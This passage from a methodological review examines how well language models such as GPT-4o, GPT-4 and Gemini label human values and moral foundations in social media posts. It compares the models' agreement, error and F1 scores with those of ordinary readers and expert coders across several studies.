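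### Ranking posts and merging grades

For each value, Borenstein and colleagues asked three annotators to rank sets of three Reddit posts or comments by how closely they related to the value. Each annotator made 50 such rankings, and their average Spearman correlation was 0.63.

This is the same statistic as the 0.201 from X, but the task was much easier. The team chose the three texts in each set so that its classifier rated one above 0.8 for the value, one between 0.4 and 0.6, and one below 0.2. Ranking a prayer request, a family anecdote and a question about printer ink by how strongly they express tradition takes less judgement than weighing nineteen values within one post.

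The number of points on a scale also affects measured agreement. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) refers to earlier work that labelled values as absent, weakly expressed or strongly expressed, then reduced the three levels to two. With two levels, language models' labels agreed closely with people's. Merging levels removes disagreements about strength, so readers can agree closely on yes-or-no labels while differing widely on a 0 to 6 scale. For example, if every rating above 0 counts as "yes", two readers who rate a post 1 and 6 for caring agree completely, while two who rate it 0 and 1 disagree.

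A researcher who only wants to know whether a post mentions a value may not mind losing those differences. Ranking posts by how strongly they express the value requires the finer scale, on which people agree less.

### When a language model chooses the posts

Borenstein and colleagues considered using random Reddit posts but decided that most would express no Schwartz value, so annotators would spend their time on a dataset with very few positive examples. Using a model to find better candidates solves this problem, but the test then uses posts selected by a model instead of a random sample.

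Suppose that 50 of 1,000 posts express a certain value. A model flags 100 posts, including 40 of the 50, and researchers give only the flagged posts to annotators. If the researchers then test the same model on those posts, it appears to find every example of the value, with a recall of 100% instead of 80%, because the 10 it missed are excluded. Its accuracy drops from 93% to 40%, because the 890 posts it correctly left unflagged are excluded too.

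The X data have a milder form of this problem. GPT-4o gave every sampled post a score of at least 4 for at least one value, so the sample excludes posts in which people see a value but GPT-4o scored none that high. But people rated each post for all nineteen values, so they could still find values that GPT-4o had missed.

GPT-4o's screening was generous. Among the posts it selected for a value, people's average rating for that value ranged from 0.47 for dominance to 3.08 for preservation of nature. The selected posts still scored significantly higher than the rest for eighteen of the nineteen values. The exception was humility, for which the selected posts averaged 1.43 and the rest 1.35.

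Epstein and colleagues sampled posts from real users' feeds so that each value was about equally represented, however rare it was. They describe the posts as representative of those feeds, but this is less true of the posts' content than of their source. The average ratings in the dataset therefore don't measure how often people on X encounter a value.

Milkova and Rudnev selected VKontakte posts less directly, using a filter for value-expressive posts trained on 5,035 examples labelled by ChatGPT and crowd workers. They kept ChatGPT's label unless the crowd workers unanimously said that a post expressed no value. The crowd workers could therefore correct ChatGPT when it wrongly labelled a post as expressing a value, but not when it missed one. They tuned the filter to let doubtful posts through, which should have limited the effect of these misses.

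Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, were the strictest in selecting clear cases. They started with 70,649 Russian texts, most of them from collections of sensitive or inappropriate messages. Two language models labelled 43,165 of these and chose the same main value for 14,516. The team took 100 high-scoring texts for each of the ten values and showed each text to two people, who had to pick its most prominent value and could not answer "none".

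The two people agreed on 62.4% of the texts (kappa 0.58), even though two models had already agreed on the main value in each. Where the people agreed, they chose the same value as the models on 611 of 624 texts. This gives only limited support for the models' labels, because texts on which people would agree and the models would not had little chance of entering the sample. The test also cannot show whether a model assigns values to texts that express none, because every text had to receive a value.

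### Earlier collections and the single correct label

The datasets behind earlier classifiers were not designed to study differences between readers. *ValueNet* (2021) contains more than 20,000 short descriptions of social situations, which its creators found by searching for words related to values. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each description by their own attitude towards it, with a particular value in mind.

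Borenstein and colleagues used *ValueNet* to train their relevance model, counting both positive and negative attitudes as evidence that a value was present. Their classifier therefore learned to recognise values in text partly from labels that recorded how annotators felt about a situation, which is not quite the same as judging what a text expresses.

The other part of its training data came from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), for which people labeled 5,270 arguments from four geographical cultures. Borenstein and colleagues report that agreement averaged an alpha of 0.49. This is only moderate, even though an argument usually includes a reason for its conclusion, which gives annotators more information than many posts do.

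Epstein and colleagues criticise this line of work for assuming that each text has one correct label. The criticism applies to the Reddit team's test of its stance model. Two annotators labelled 200 posts and comments as positive, negative or neutral towards a value and reached a kappa of 0.47. They then discussed their disagreements until they had a single label for every text, and the team scored the model against those labels. The final labels don't show whether the discussion corrected careless answers or led one annotator to give way to the other on texts that support both readings.

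The Reddit team called the task subjective and accepted that some noise was unavoidable. Borenstein, a member of that team, went further later the same year in a doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2024). He argues that ambiguity researchers treat as noise can reflect several valid interpretations, shaped by readers' backgrounds. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues also warn that merging annotations into one label can hide useful information about disagreement, and they test ways to predict which arguments people will read differently.

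## Agreement between language models and ordinary readers of X posts

People who rated the same X post agreed only weakly, so a model can agree with one reader as well as another reader does without matching anyone closely. *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Whose Values?*, compared GPT-4o's agreement with readers to readers' agreement with each other. It measured both by Spearman correlation and tested every version of the model on the 1,496 held-out posts.

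| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-4o | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| The rounded average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus labels | 0.294 |

Zero-shot GPT-4o agreed with readers slightly less than they agreed with each other, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001). After fine-tuning, the model agreed with a reader more than another person did, and about as much as the average of eight or more other people. The number eight is approximate because most posts had too few raters for such an average (the median was six). Another version, which adjusted its ratings to each reader, reached an agreement of 0.334.

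Under the simple model in which each person's ratings have a shared part and a personal part, zero-shot GPT-4o's ratings would correlate at 0.37 with the shared part, a single person's at 0.45, and fine-tuned GPT-4o's at 0.66. Fine-tuning would then have moved GPT-4o from slightly below a typical reader to well above one, though still some way from matching the shared part.

### How the team fine-tuned GPT-4o

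Fine-tuning adjusts a model's internal numbers so that it is more likely to give the answers in a set of examples. Epstein and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each. For each post, they correlated the ratings of every pair of annotators and averaged the results. They kept the 600 posts with the highest averages and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them to give the consensus label for each of the nineteen values.

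The model therefore learned from posts that people read in similar ways, and these posts probably also expressed more values than usual. Rank correlation is low or undefined when readers see almost no values in a post, so a post that everyone agreed expressed no values was unlikely to be among the 600. The test posts did not have to meet the same standard of agreement, so the improvement carried over to less clear cases.

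The researchers split the training and test data by post, and the people whose ratings were used for testing had also rated some of the posts the model trained on. The experiment shows that the model can apply what it learned to new posts, but it doesn't test the model on a new group of readers.

### What fine-tuning may have taught the model

The rise from 0.165 to 0.294 has several possible explanations. GPT-4o may have learned what ordinary readers take the values to mean, for example that many of them see humility in a warning against hasty judgement. It may have learned how they use the 0 to 6 scale, or how often they see each value regardless of the post.

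Learning when to answer 0 could raise the correlation. Suppose readers give caring a 4, dependability a 2 and everything else a 0. The model gives caring a 6, dependability a 5, six other values faintly connected to the post a 1, and the rest a 0. The correlation is 0.61. If the model learns to answer 0 for faint connections, the correlation rises to 1, although its understanding of the values hasn't changed. Learning to give lower ratings across the board can't explain the rise, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings.

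Knowing how often readers see each value could help about as much. On posts that GPT-4o had scored below 4 for a value, readers' average rating ranged from 0.21 for personal security to 1.35 for humility. A program could rank the values by these averages and give every post the same ranking. Its correlation with readers would be about 0.09 if each reader saw exactly one value in each post, and saw the values in proportion to the averages. If each reader saw four equally strong values, the correlation would be about 0.18, which is higher than zero-shot GPT-4o's.

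These estimates are rough but large compared with the improvement of 0.13. They also apply to the agreement between people, which may come partly from a shared tendency to see caring in nearly every post and personal security in almost none.

GPT-4o without fine-tuning may have different tendencies from ordinary readers. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used it to label 212,663 posts from people's X feeds, and it found stimulation and hedonism most often. Among Epstein's readers, humility, caring and dependability had the highest averages on posts not selected for them, while stimulation was in the lower third. The posts were different, so their content could explain part of the contrast.

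The ratings for humility show why the explanations are hard to separate. Readers rated humility about 1.4 on average whether or not GPT-4o had found it in a post, so the model's definition of humility seems to have differed from theirs. Fine-tuning may have corrected this, but a model's ratings could also move closer to readers' ratings if it rated humility 1 in nearly every post.

The experiment compares GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning as a whole, so it can rule out a uniform stretching of the scale but can't separate the remaining explanations. A useful control would be to fine-tune another copy on the same labels shuffled among the posts. That copy could learn how often readers see each value and when they answer 0, but not which posts express which values. Any advantage of the properly trained model over this copy would have to come from the content of the posts.

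Another approach is to correlate the model's ratings with readers' ratings across posts, one value at a time, so that how common a value is overall doesn't affect the result. Epstein and colleagues calculated these correlations but published them as a colour chart without numbers.

Frequencies probably don't explain everything. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's choice of posts matched readers' ratings to some extent for every value except humility, so it was responding to what the posts said. A fixed ranking would also be unlikely to match the average ratings of eight people who had read the post.

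### Error against the consensus

Epstein and colleagues also measured how far, in scale points, the fine-tuned model's predictions were from the consensus label. The model's mean absolute error was 0.763, compared with 1.113 for an individual annotator. The model's error was smaller for all nineteen values, with the largest difference for humility (0.971 against 1.620) and the smallest for personal security (0.395 against 0.414).

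A useful baseline is a program that always answers 0, whose error is roughly the average rating. The researchers give readers' average ratings separately for posts that GPT-4o had scored 4 or more on a value and for the rest, but not the size of each group, so the program's error can only be estimated. Every sampled post had at least one score of 4 or more. The error would average about 0.77 over the nineteen values if the typical post had exactly one such score, and about 0.86 if it had three.

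The fine-tuned model is therefore at best moderately closer to the consensus than a program that always answers 0, and that program is much closer than an individual person. For dominance, the program is probably closer than the model. Readers' average rating was 0.47 on posts that GPT-4o had picked out for dominance and 0.37 on the others, so always answering 0 would give an error between those figures, which is lower than the model's 0.566.

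Beating people on this measure is therefore weak evidence that a model identifies the values they see. The correlation of 0.294 is better evidence, since a program that always answers 0 has no rank correlation with anyone. Epstein and colleagues do not report the error of zero-shot GPT-4o, so we can't use the errors to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

### A labeller with two worked examples

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Epstein's study, needed value labels for re-ranking people's feeds. They presented their work in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They too used GPT-4o, but they included two example posts that they had rated themselves in the prompt (few-shot prompting) instead of fine-tuning the model.

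The prompt begins with short definitions of all nineteen values, some under plainer names such as "wealth" and "lawfulness". It uses the same 0 to 6 scale as Epstein's prompt. The model can also accept a post's images and the titles and descriptions of its links. For a reply, the labeller averages the ratings of all the posts in the conversation.

One of the worked examples announces a White House initiative on women's health research. The researchers gave it a 5 for dependability and for universal concern, a 4 for caring and a 3 for tolerance. They gave the other, an eyewitness report of people shot while carrying white flags, a 6 for caring, a 5 for universal concern and a 3 for tolerance. Every other rating is 0. The examples show the model that most values should get a 0, but neither has a positive rating for a value outside Self-Transcendence. Schwartz's definition of caring would require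 a post to be about people close to its author, and neither post is, so the examples also suggest a broader meaning of caring.

To validate the labeller, the team compared it with the consensus on 4,503 of Epstein's posts, each with four to ten raters. (The main text of their paper gives the number as 4,562.) They report both the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared difference. An error of 4 on one post and none on three others has the same mean absolute error as an error of 1 on all four, but twice the root mean squared error.

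| Value | Mean absolute error, person | Mean absolute error, labeller | Root mean squared error, person | Root mean squared error, labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nineteen | 1.07 | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.45 |
| Tradition | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Hedonism | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1.87 | 1.50 |
| Humility | 1.53 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Achievement | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.65 | 1.58 |
| Stimulation | 0.93 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
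| Personal security | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 1.27 |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write that the labeller had a larger mean absolute error than people for stimulation, hedonism and achievement. In their table, however, the three values with a larger error are stimulation, achievement and personal security, and the labeller did better than people on hedonism. Personal security is also the only value for which the labeller had a larger root mean squared error than people.

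The team concludes that the labeller avoids extreme errors and is closer to the consensus than a person is. People were compared with a slightly smaller group of raters than the labeller was, but this doesn't fully explain the labeller's lower root mean squared error. With six raters per post, scoring the labeller against the same smaller groups would raise its error only from 1.45 to about 1.48.

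A program that always answers 0 is again hard to beat on mean absolute error. Its error would reach the labeller's 0.95 only if GPT-4o had scored the typical sampled post 4 or more on about five values. For dominance, interpersonal conformity and personal security, readers' average scores are so low that the program would have a lower error than the labeller no matter how many sampled posts GPT-4o had scored 4 or more on those values.

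The labels still contain information, because people in the team's experiments could usually tell which of two feeds the labels had helped to rank. A program that outputs only 0 couldn't re-rank a feed at all.

### Why the two sets of errors are not comparable

The difference between the fine-tuned model's error (0.763) and the few-shot labeller's (0.95) doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the tests used different sets of posts. The error of an individual person also differed, at 1.113 in one test and 1.07 in the other, although the ratings came from the same survey. Epstein and colleagues rounded the consensus to a whole number, while Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe theirs as the mean rating and do not mention rounding.

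The readers and the labeller also had different instructions. Epstein's survey asked readers which group of values was most relevant to a post, "either in support of or in opposition to" it. Jahanbakhsh's prompt told the labeller to count a value only if the post supports it. If a post attacks family customs, readers might rate it 6 for tradition, while the labeller should answer 0. The validation would then record an error of 6, even though both had followed their instructions. This probably makes the labeller look less accurate than it is, but the published errors don't show by how much.

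The two studies measure different things, so one can find GPT-4o worse than a person and the other can find it better without contradiction. The correlation of 0.165 measures whether zero-shot GPT-4o puts the values in the same order as an individual reader. The error of 0.95 measures how far the few-shot labeller is from an average of several readers. A model that gives low ratings can come close to that average even if it puts the values in the wrong order. We can't tell whether the two worked examples helped without a correlation for the few-shot labeller or an error for the zero-shot model.

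### The models tested and newer ones

Both studies report results only for GPT-4o, which was two years old when Epstein's paper appeared in final form in May 2026. No published study appears to have tested a model released in 2026 against ordinary readers' ratings of X posts.

*Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts* (Milkova and Rudnev, 2026), one of the closest tests, compared several language models on real social media posts, but the posts were not in English and the models were judged against experts' labels rather than ordinary readers'. The models interpreted the values differently from one another, so GPT-4o's results may not be typical of language models in general.

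Chetvergov and colleagues tested newer models on their 1,000 Russian texts. Each model had to name the most prominent of the ten original values without seeing definitions. Gemma-4-26B gave the reference answer most often, for 85.9% of the texts, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 80.6%. The average over twenty models was 68.3%.

People's individual answers matched the reference answers 78.1% of the time. The reference answers came from two other language models, so this doesn't show that Gemma reads values better than people do. Forcing a choice of one value also leaves out much of what made the X posts difficult.

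A newer model might well rank the values in an X post more like readers do. But GPT-4o may have fallen short partly because it lacked information about how these particular readers rate posts, such as how readily they see humility. A more capable model would not necessarily have that information without examples of their ratings.

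## Agreement between language models and expert coders, and the over-attribution of values

Language models should agree more with experts than with ordinary readers, since models and experts both work from Schwartz's definitions. Milkova and Rudnev's VKontakte study is the most detailed comparison of models with experts. In it, OpenAI's models found most of the values that the experts found, but also many that the experts did not.

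### Whether a post expresses any value

Milkova and Rudnev found that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and crowd workers had the same F1 score, 0.65, in detecting whether a post expressed any value. GPT-3.5 missed fewer of the posts that did (recall of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for the crowd workers), but it also attributed values to more posts that expressed none (precision of 0.56, compared with 0.64).

For every 100 posts in which the experts saw a value, GPT-3.5 labeled 76 with that value, along with about 60 posts in which the experts did not see it. The crowd workers labeled 65 of the 100 and about 37 others. They therefore assigned values about as often as the experts did, though partly to different posts, while GPT-3.5 assigned them about a third more often.

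Many of GPT-3.5's extra labels went to advertisements and stock inspirational messages. A text that urges people to follow their dreams mentions a value, so its wording gives some reason to label it. An expert may leave it unlabeled because no particular person is expressing that value. Some of these errors may therefore come from different ideas of what counts as expressing a value.

### Five votes on each value

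The team asked GPT-4 about each of the ten values five times. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to 0.1 so that the answers would rarely differ when the text was clear. They changed the random seed and the order of the posts each time, which let the answers vary in doubtful cases.

The table compares GPT-4 with the experts' majority label on the 2,000 cases from the single-value round, averaged over the ten values.

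| Votes required | Cases in which GPT-4 found the value | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 735 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 561 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 of 5 | 371 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Requiring more votes removes wrong labels but also loses right ones, and four votes gave the best balance.

According to counts worked out from the results for each value, most of the experts saw the value in 347 of the 2,000 cases. With three votes required, GPT-4 identified it in 735, more than twice as many. GPT-4 missed only 35 of the experts' 347 cases but included 423 that most of the experts had not.

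| GPT-4's votes for the value | Cases | Cases in which most experts saw it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 371 | 215 | 58% |
| 4 | 190 | 72 | 38% |
| 3 | 174 | 25 | 14% |
| 0 to 2 | 1,265 | 35 | 3% |

### Why a consistent model can still be wrong

GPT-4's five answers agreed with each other much more than the three experts did, with an average kappa of 0.65 against 0.30. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was more accurate, because all five answers come from the same model with the same instructions, and a misunderstanding that affects one will usually affect the others. A program that found achievement in every post containing the word "work" would have a kappa of 1 across repeated runs, however inaccurate its labels were. Experts can share misunderstandings too, but they are separate people, so their agreement is better evidence of accuracy.

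In 156 of the 371 cases where GPT-4 found a value all five times, most of the experts did not see it. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports even greater consistency on another task. When a language model annotated the same texts five times, its scores had an intraclass correlation of at least 0.994, where 1 means that repeated scores are identical. The paper warns that "consistency is not validity", because a model can very reliably measure something other than what the researcher intended.

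Repeated answers are still useful for ranking cases, because the more often GPT-4 found a value, the more likely the experts were to have seen it. The average of GPT-4's answers and the average of the experts' had an intraclass correlation of 0.67, which Milkova and Rudnev call moderate. But if GPT-4 finds a value five times out of five, that doesn't mean that experts are certain, or even very likely, to agree.

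Votes from different models should cancel more errors than repeated votes from one model. Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, using 12 two-hour interviews with people in China. Six experts and four open-weight models identified the three most prominent Schwartz values in each interview. A majority vote among three models had an F1 about 0.10 higher than the average single model. Two of the models gave answers that varied less across differently worded prompts than the experts' answers varied from one another, which the team interprets as overconfidence.

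That gain is less impressive than it looks because one of the four models was very weak and lowered the average. The voted labels had an F1 of about 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of the best model, Qwen3. An expert compared with the other experts scored 0.58. With only 12 interviews, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Turning votes into soft labels

Milkova and Rudnev used GPT-4's votes to train a smaller model to label all 1.1 million posts. In the 20,000 training posts, about 12% of the soft labels were 1 (four or five votes), 4% were 0.6 (three votes) and the rest were 0.

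The middle label marks doubtful cases for the smaller model. The team also tried using the plain average of the five votes, so that two votes would give 0.4. This pushed the smaller model's predictions towards the middle of the scale and made clear cases harder to distinguish from weak ones.

The soft labels reflect how consistent GPT-4 was, and they are much higher than the experts' support justifies. A majority of experts saw the value in only 14% of the cases with three votes, which were labelled 0.6, and in only 38% of the cases with four votes, which were labelled 1. The smaller model therefore learned to reproduce GPT-4's over-attribution along with its better judgements.

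The label could instead be the experts' support, for example 0.14 for three votes and 0.58 for five. The right numbers might differ for the training posts, because the 2,000 expert cases were not a random sample. Such labels could also push predictions towards the middle, as the plain average did.

### A smaller classifier trained on GPT-4's labels

The smaller model was XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model from 2019 that turns text into numbers instead of writing an answer. Milkova and Rudnev chose it after trying seven models of this kind. The model gives each post a probability for each of the ten values, and a value counts as present if its probability exceeds a cutoff. They set the cutoff to maximise F1 against GPT-4's labels, so how often the classifier marks values as present also depends on how often GPT-4 did.

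| Compared with | Classifier's F1 | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels on 4,000 new posts | 0.71 | – |
| Experts' majority labels on 1,000 posts | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The 0.71 measures how closely the classifier matches GPT-4. A perfect copy of GPT-4 would score 1 on that test but only 0.53 against the experts. The study's abstract also gives an F1 of 0.83, which averages the score for "yes" answers with the score for "no" answers. The score for "no" answers is higher because most posts don't express most values.

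GPT-4 and the classifier score equally against the experts when the answers for all ten values are pooled, which gives common values more weight. If each value counts equally, GPT-4's average F1 is 0.46 and the classifier's is 0.41, because the classifier did worse on several of the rarer values. However, the classifier is free and can label a million posts without any further calls to GPT-4.

Grouping the ten values into four domains raised F1 to 0.64 for GPT-4 and 0.63 for the classifier. Milkova and Rudnev infer that many of the disagreements were over related values. But part of the rise comes from domains being more common than single values. A program that assigned all four domains to every post would have an F1 of about 0.51.

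Distances on the value circle also show that the disagreements weren't all between closely related values. GPT-4's choices were on average 0.40 away from the experts', somewhat more than the 0.31 between neighbouring values. In about a fifth of the posts, the distance was more than 0.60, which is close to what two random choices would give. The disagreement tended to be larger for longer posts, perhaps because they offer more values to choose from.

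### Changing the model or the prompt

These scores are specific to particular models and instructions. In their June 2026 study, *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev compared different models, prompts and languages of instruction, and found that the models interpreted the values differently. Replacing one model with another can therefore change a study's results even if the posts stay the same.

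The two researchers also "calibrated" their prompts over several rounds, revising them each time to address differences between the model's labels and the experts'. This reduced wrong attributions and brought the labels closer to the experts'. They also used the recurring errors to write rules for which labels an expert should check by hand. They again trained a smaller model on soft labels, and report that it kept the theory-based interpretation of the values and information about doubtful cases.

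They argue that a text may allow several plausible interpretations, but that the theory's definitions rule some of them out. If so, part of GPT-4's over-attribution in the earlier study was avoidable. But calibration can't show that the experts were right, because it uses their labels as the standard. A prompt adjusted to one panel's habits might also match another panel's labels less well.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's labels even when the meaning stays the same. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) examines this effect and finds enough instability to recommend a majority vote, which costs about ten times as much to run.

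Asking about all the categories together may also help. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared one prompt covering all five moral foundations with a separate prompt for each. On Reddit comments, the joint prompt raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation. Adding the model's labels for the other four foundations to each separate prompt raised F1 by a similar amount. The model apparently judges a category better when it has information about which others apply.

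### Values in TikTok videos

The VKontakte classifier learned from GPT-4's labels and agreed with the experts no more than GPT-4 did. *The Value of Nothing* (Starovolsky-Shitrit, Neduva and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that learns from people's labels can do better than a general-purpose one. It used 890 TikTok videos by influencers popular with children and teenagers. Two trained annotators marked each of the nineteen values as present, absent or contradicted in each video, and a third person settled their disagreements. In one video, a man who has never played tennis tries to return a professional's serves. The labels record achievement as present, because he keeps trying, and face as contradicted, because he shows himself failing.

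The team gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, the definitions and some examples. They also used Gemini to turn each video into a written script, then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller model, to predict the annotators' labels from the scripts. The scores below are F1 averages in which common values count for more.

| Model | Values present | Values contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on annotators' labels, from scripts | 0.49 | 0.42 |
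| Gemini, from videos | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Gemini, from scripts | 0.33 | 0.21 |

RoBERTa did best even though it never saw the videos, only scripts that sometimes left out the main point. One script described a man pretending to drive a car but left out that he was floating around the room. RoBERTa probably learned from the annotators' labels where they drew the line between a value that is present and one that is only related to the content, which is hard to convey in a definition. Gemini did better than RoBERTa on some values that had few training examples.

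Starovolsky-Shitrit and colleagues have no explanation for Gemini's low score on contradicted values. Their averages combine missed values with wrongly added ones, so the averages don't show whether Gemini over-attributed values as GPT-4 did.

### Two models label the same story morals

Models can differ widely in how often they find values in the same text. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, asked people in 14 language groups to read summaries of novels and write down the moral of each story. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled these 588 morals with the ten Schwartz values, using the same prompt from Chen and colleagues. GPT-4o assigned an average of 0.8 values per moral and assigned none to 35.9% of the morals. Gemini assigned an average of 2.4 and assigned none to 4.8%.

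The two models nevertheless agreed on 85.3% of all labels, including those for another 392 morals that language models had written. They also ranked the values similarly by frequency, with a correlation of 0.87. The difference in how many values they assigned accounts for nearly all of the remaining 15%. Gemini therefore seems to have assigned almost every value that GPT-4o did, plus many more. For instance, only Gemini assigned achievement to the moral "Even in adversity, one can find strength and create something new."

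Wu and Piper suggest that the two models apply different thresholds, so the same hint of a value can be enough for one model but not the other. Because no human labelled the morals for values, the comparison can't show which threshold is closer to a human reader's. It does show that the share of texts labelled as expressing a value may depend more on the model than on the texts.

Both models found values more often in morals written by language models. GPT-4o found no values in 2.6% of these, and Gemini found none in 0.1%. Testing on model-written texts may therefore make the task look easier than it is with people's own writing.

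### A low threshold or overlooked values

A model may over-attribute values because it recognises the same signs of a value as the experts do but requires fewer of them to assign a label. If so, a higher cutoff should help. Chen and colleagues used one on descriptions of societies around the world, in which most of the moral categories were rare. They counted a category as present only if its probability was among the top 5%, which keeps the number of labels realistic. Setting such a cutoff requires a rough idea of how common the category is.

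The VKontakte data allow a test of this explanation. When a value counted only if GPT-4 found it five times out of five, GPT-4 identified 371 cases, close to the experts' 347. But the two sets shared only 215 cases, so GPT-4 still added 156 that the experts hadn't identified and now missed 132 that they had. A low threshold can explain why GPT-4 assigned too many values, but not why GPT-4 and the experts chose different posts. The test is imperfect because a value that GPT-4 finds five times isn't necessarily one that the post expresses strongly.

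The remaining mismatch between GPT-4 and the experts may be no larger than the mismatch among the experts themselves. Averaged over the ten values, the kappa between GPT-4's unanimous labels and the experts' majority is about 0.47. A fourth expert who agreed with each of the other three as weakly as they agreed with one another would probably reach a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.40 with their majority. This rough estimate suggests that the experts' labels were too uncertain to show that GPT-4, with its higher threshold, was worse than another expert.

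The other explanation is that the experts overlooked plausible values. A majority label leaves out any value that only one of three experts identified, so the number of model labels counted as wrong depends on how many experts have to agree. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) illustrates this with model-written texts in which a language model had already found a value. Three annotators were shown that value with three others and could choose any or none. Precision was about 77% when a value counted as correct if at least one annotator chose it. It would be about 42% if all three had to choose it, because in 46% of the texts no value had the support of all three.

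The Russian texts that Chetvergov and colleagues used show a similar gap. At least one of two people chose the models' main value for 95.0% of the texts, but both chose it for only 61.1%. However, the forced choice made it more likely that at least one person would agree with the models.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) provides a more direct test, though for moral foundations rather than Schwartz values. An independent expert reviewed posts in which models had found much more moral content than the annotators had, and agreed with the models in most cases. This shows that annotators do miss some moral content, but not how often, because the posts were chosen for their large discrepancies. The result also depends on one expert's judgment.

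Milkova and Rudnev favour a version of this second explanation for the VKontakte posts. They describe the labels of GPT-4 and the experts as coherent but different readings. They also note that GPT-4 was overconfident in some of its interpretations and leaned towards Openness to Change. GPT-4's average F1 was lower when experts could assign several values to a post, at 0.46 compared with 0.57. It should have been higher if the experts had mostly answered "no" because a related value fitted better, though the two scores came from different posts and experts.

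Plausibility is also a weak standard for judging labels, because a determined reader can connect almost any post to security or self-direction. A better test would give new experts the labels that only GPT-4 had assigned, mixed with labels that neither GPT-4 nor the first experts had assigned, without revealing which were which. If the new experts accepted GPT-4's labels much more often than the others, the first experts had probably overlooked real expressions of value. If the new experts accepted both about equally often, GPT-4's extra labels would be little better than random ones.

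## Tests on moral foundations, where annotators' errors are modelled

When a model finds a value that the annotators did not, either the model or the annotators may be wrong. Most studies of Schwartz values treat the annotators' majority or average as correct. Research on moral foundations has larger collections of labelled posts, so researchers can estimate how often the annotators are wrong.

### The theory and its labelled posts

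Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues developed from 2004, traces moral judgements to a small set of evolved intuitions, called foundations. Care concerns suffering and kindness, fairness concerns cheating and just treatment, and loyalty concerns standing by one's group. Authority concerns respect for leaders and traditions, and purity, which some researchers call sanctity, concerns what is sacred or degrading. Each foundation covers both a virtue and a vice, so posts about cruelty and posts about kindness both belong to care.

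Hoover and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus in 2020. It contains about 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. It had 23 trained annotators, and most tweets were labelled by three or four of them. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) added nearly 18,000 comments from forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral questions. A third collection, from 2021, contains about 55,000 passages from news articles. It was labelled by 654 crowd workers, but each passage had only 1.3 readers on average.

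### Counting every foundation that anyone saw

In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) compared five prompted models with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model they fine-tuned on the annotators' labels. They counted a foundation as present in a post if at least one annotator had marked it. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the five foundations.

| Model | Twitter | Reddit |
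|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the same collection | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the other collection | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, missed about half of the labels in both collections. GPT-4o-mini missed 90% of the purity labels on Reddit. Skórski and Landowska conclude that language models systematically detect too little moral content and that fine-tuning still works better than prompting.

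However, DeBERTa lost about 70% of its lead over Sonnet 4 when it was trained on one collection and tested on the other. Much of its advantage therefore came from learning how one group of annotators labelled one set of topics. That helps a researcher who wants more labels of the same kind, but it doesn't show that DeBERTa is generally better at recognising moral content.

Sonnet 4 missed loyalty where people saw it, but it also marked loyalty where nobody did, which the term "under-detection" leaves out. About 65% of its loyalty labels on Reddit were wrong under this counting rule, which treats a label as wrong only if no annotator saw the foundation in the post. Longer prompts that encouraged the models to mark more foundations didn't solve this. With such a prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed 26% of the loyalty labels on Reddit instead of 58%, but it also marked loyalty in 35% of the comments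 without that label, up from 9%. Its F1 for loyalty fell from 0.38 to 0.32.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

Counting a foundation as present whenever one annotator marks it assumes that annotators never mark a foundation that is absent. A majority vote allows for such mistakes but gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a method that estimates each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the true answer. They proposed it for medical records, where several doctors may record different answers from the same patient.

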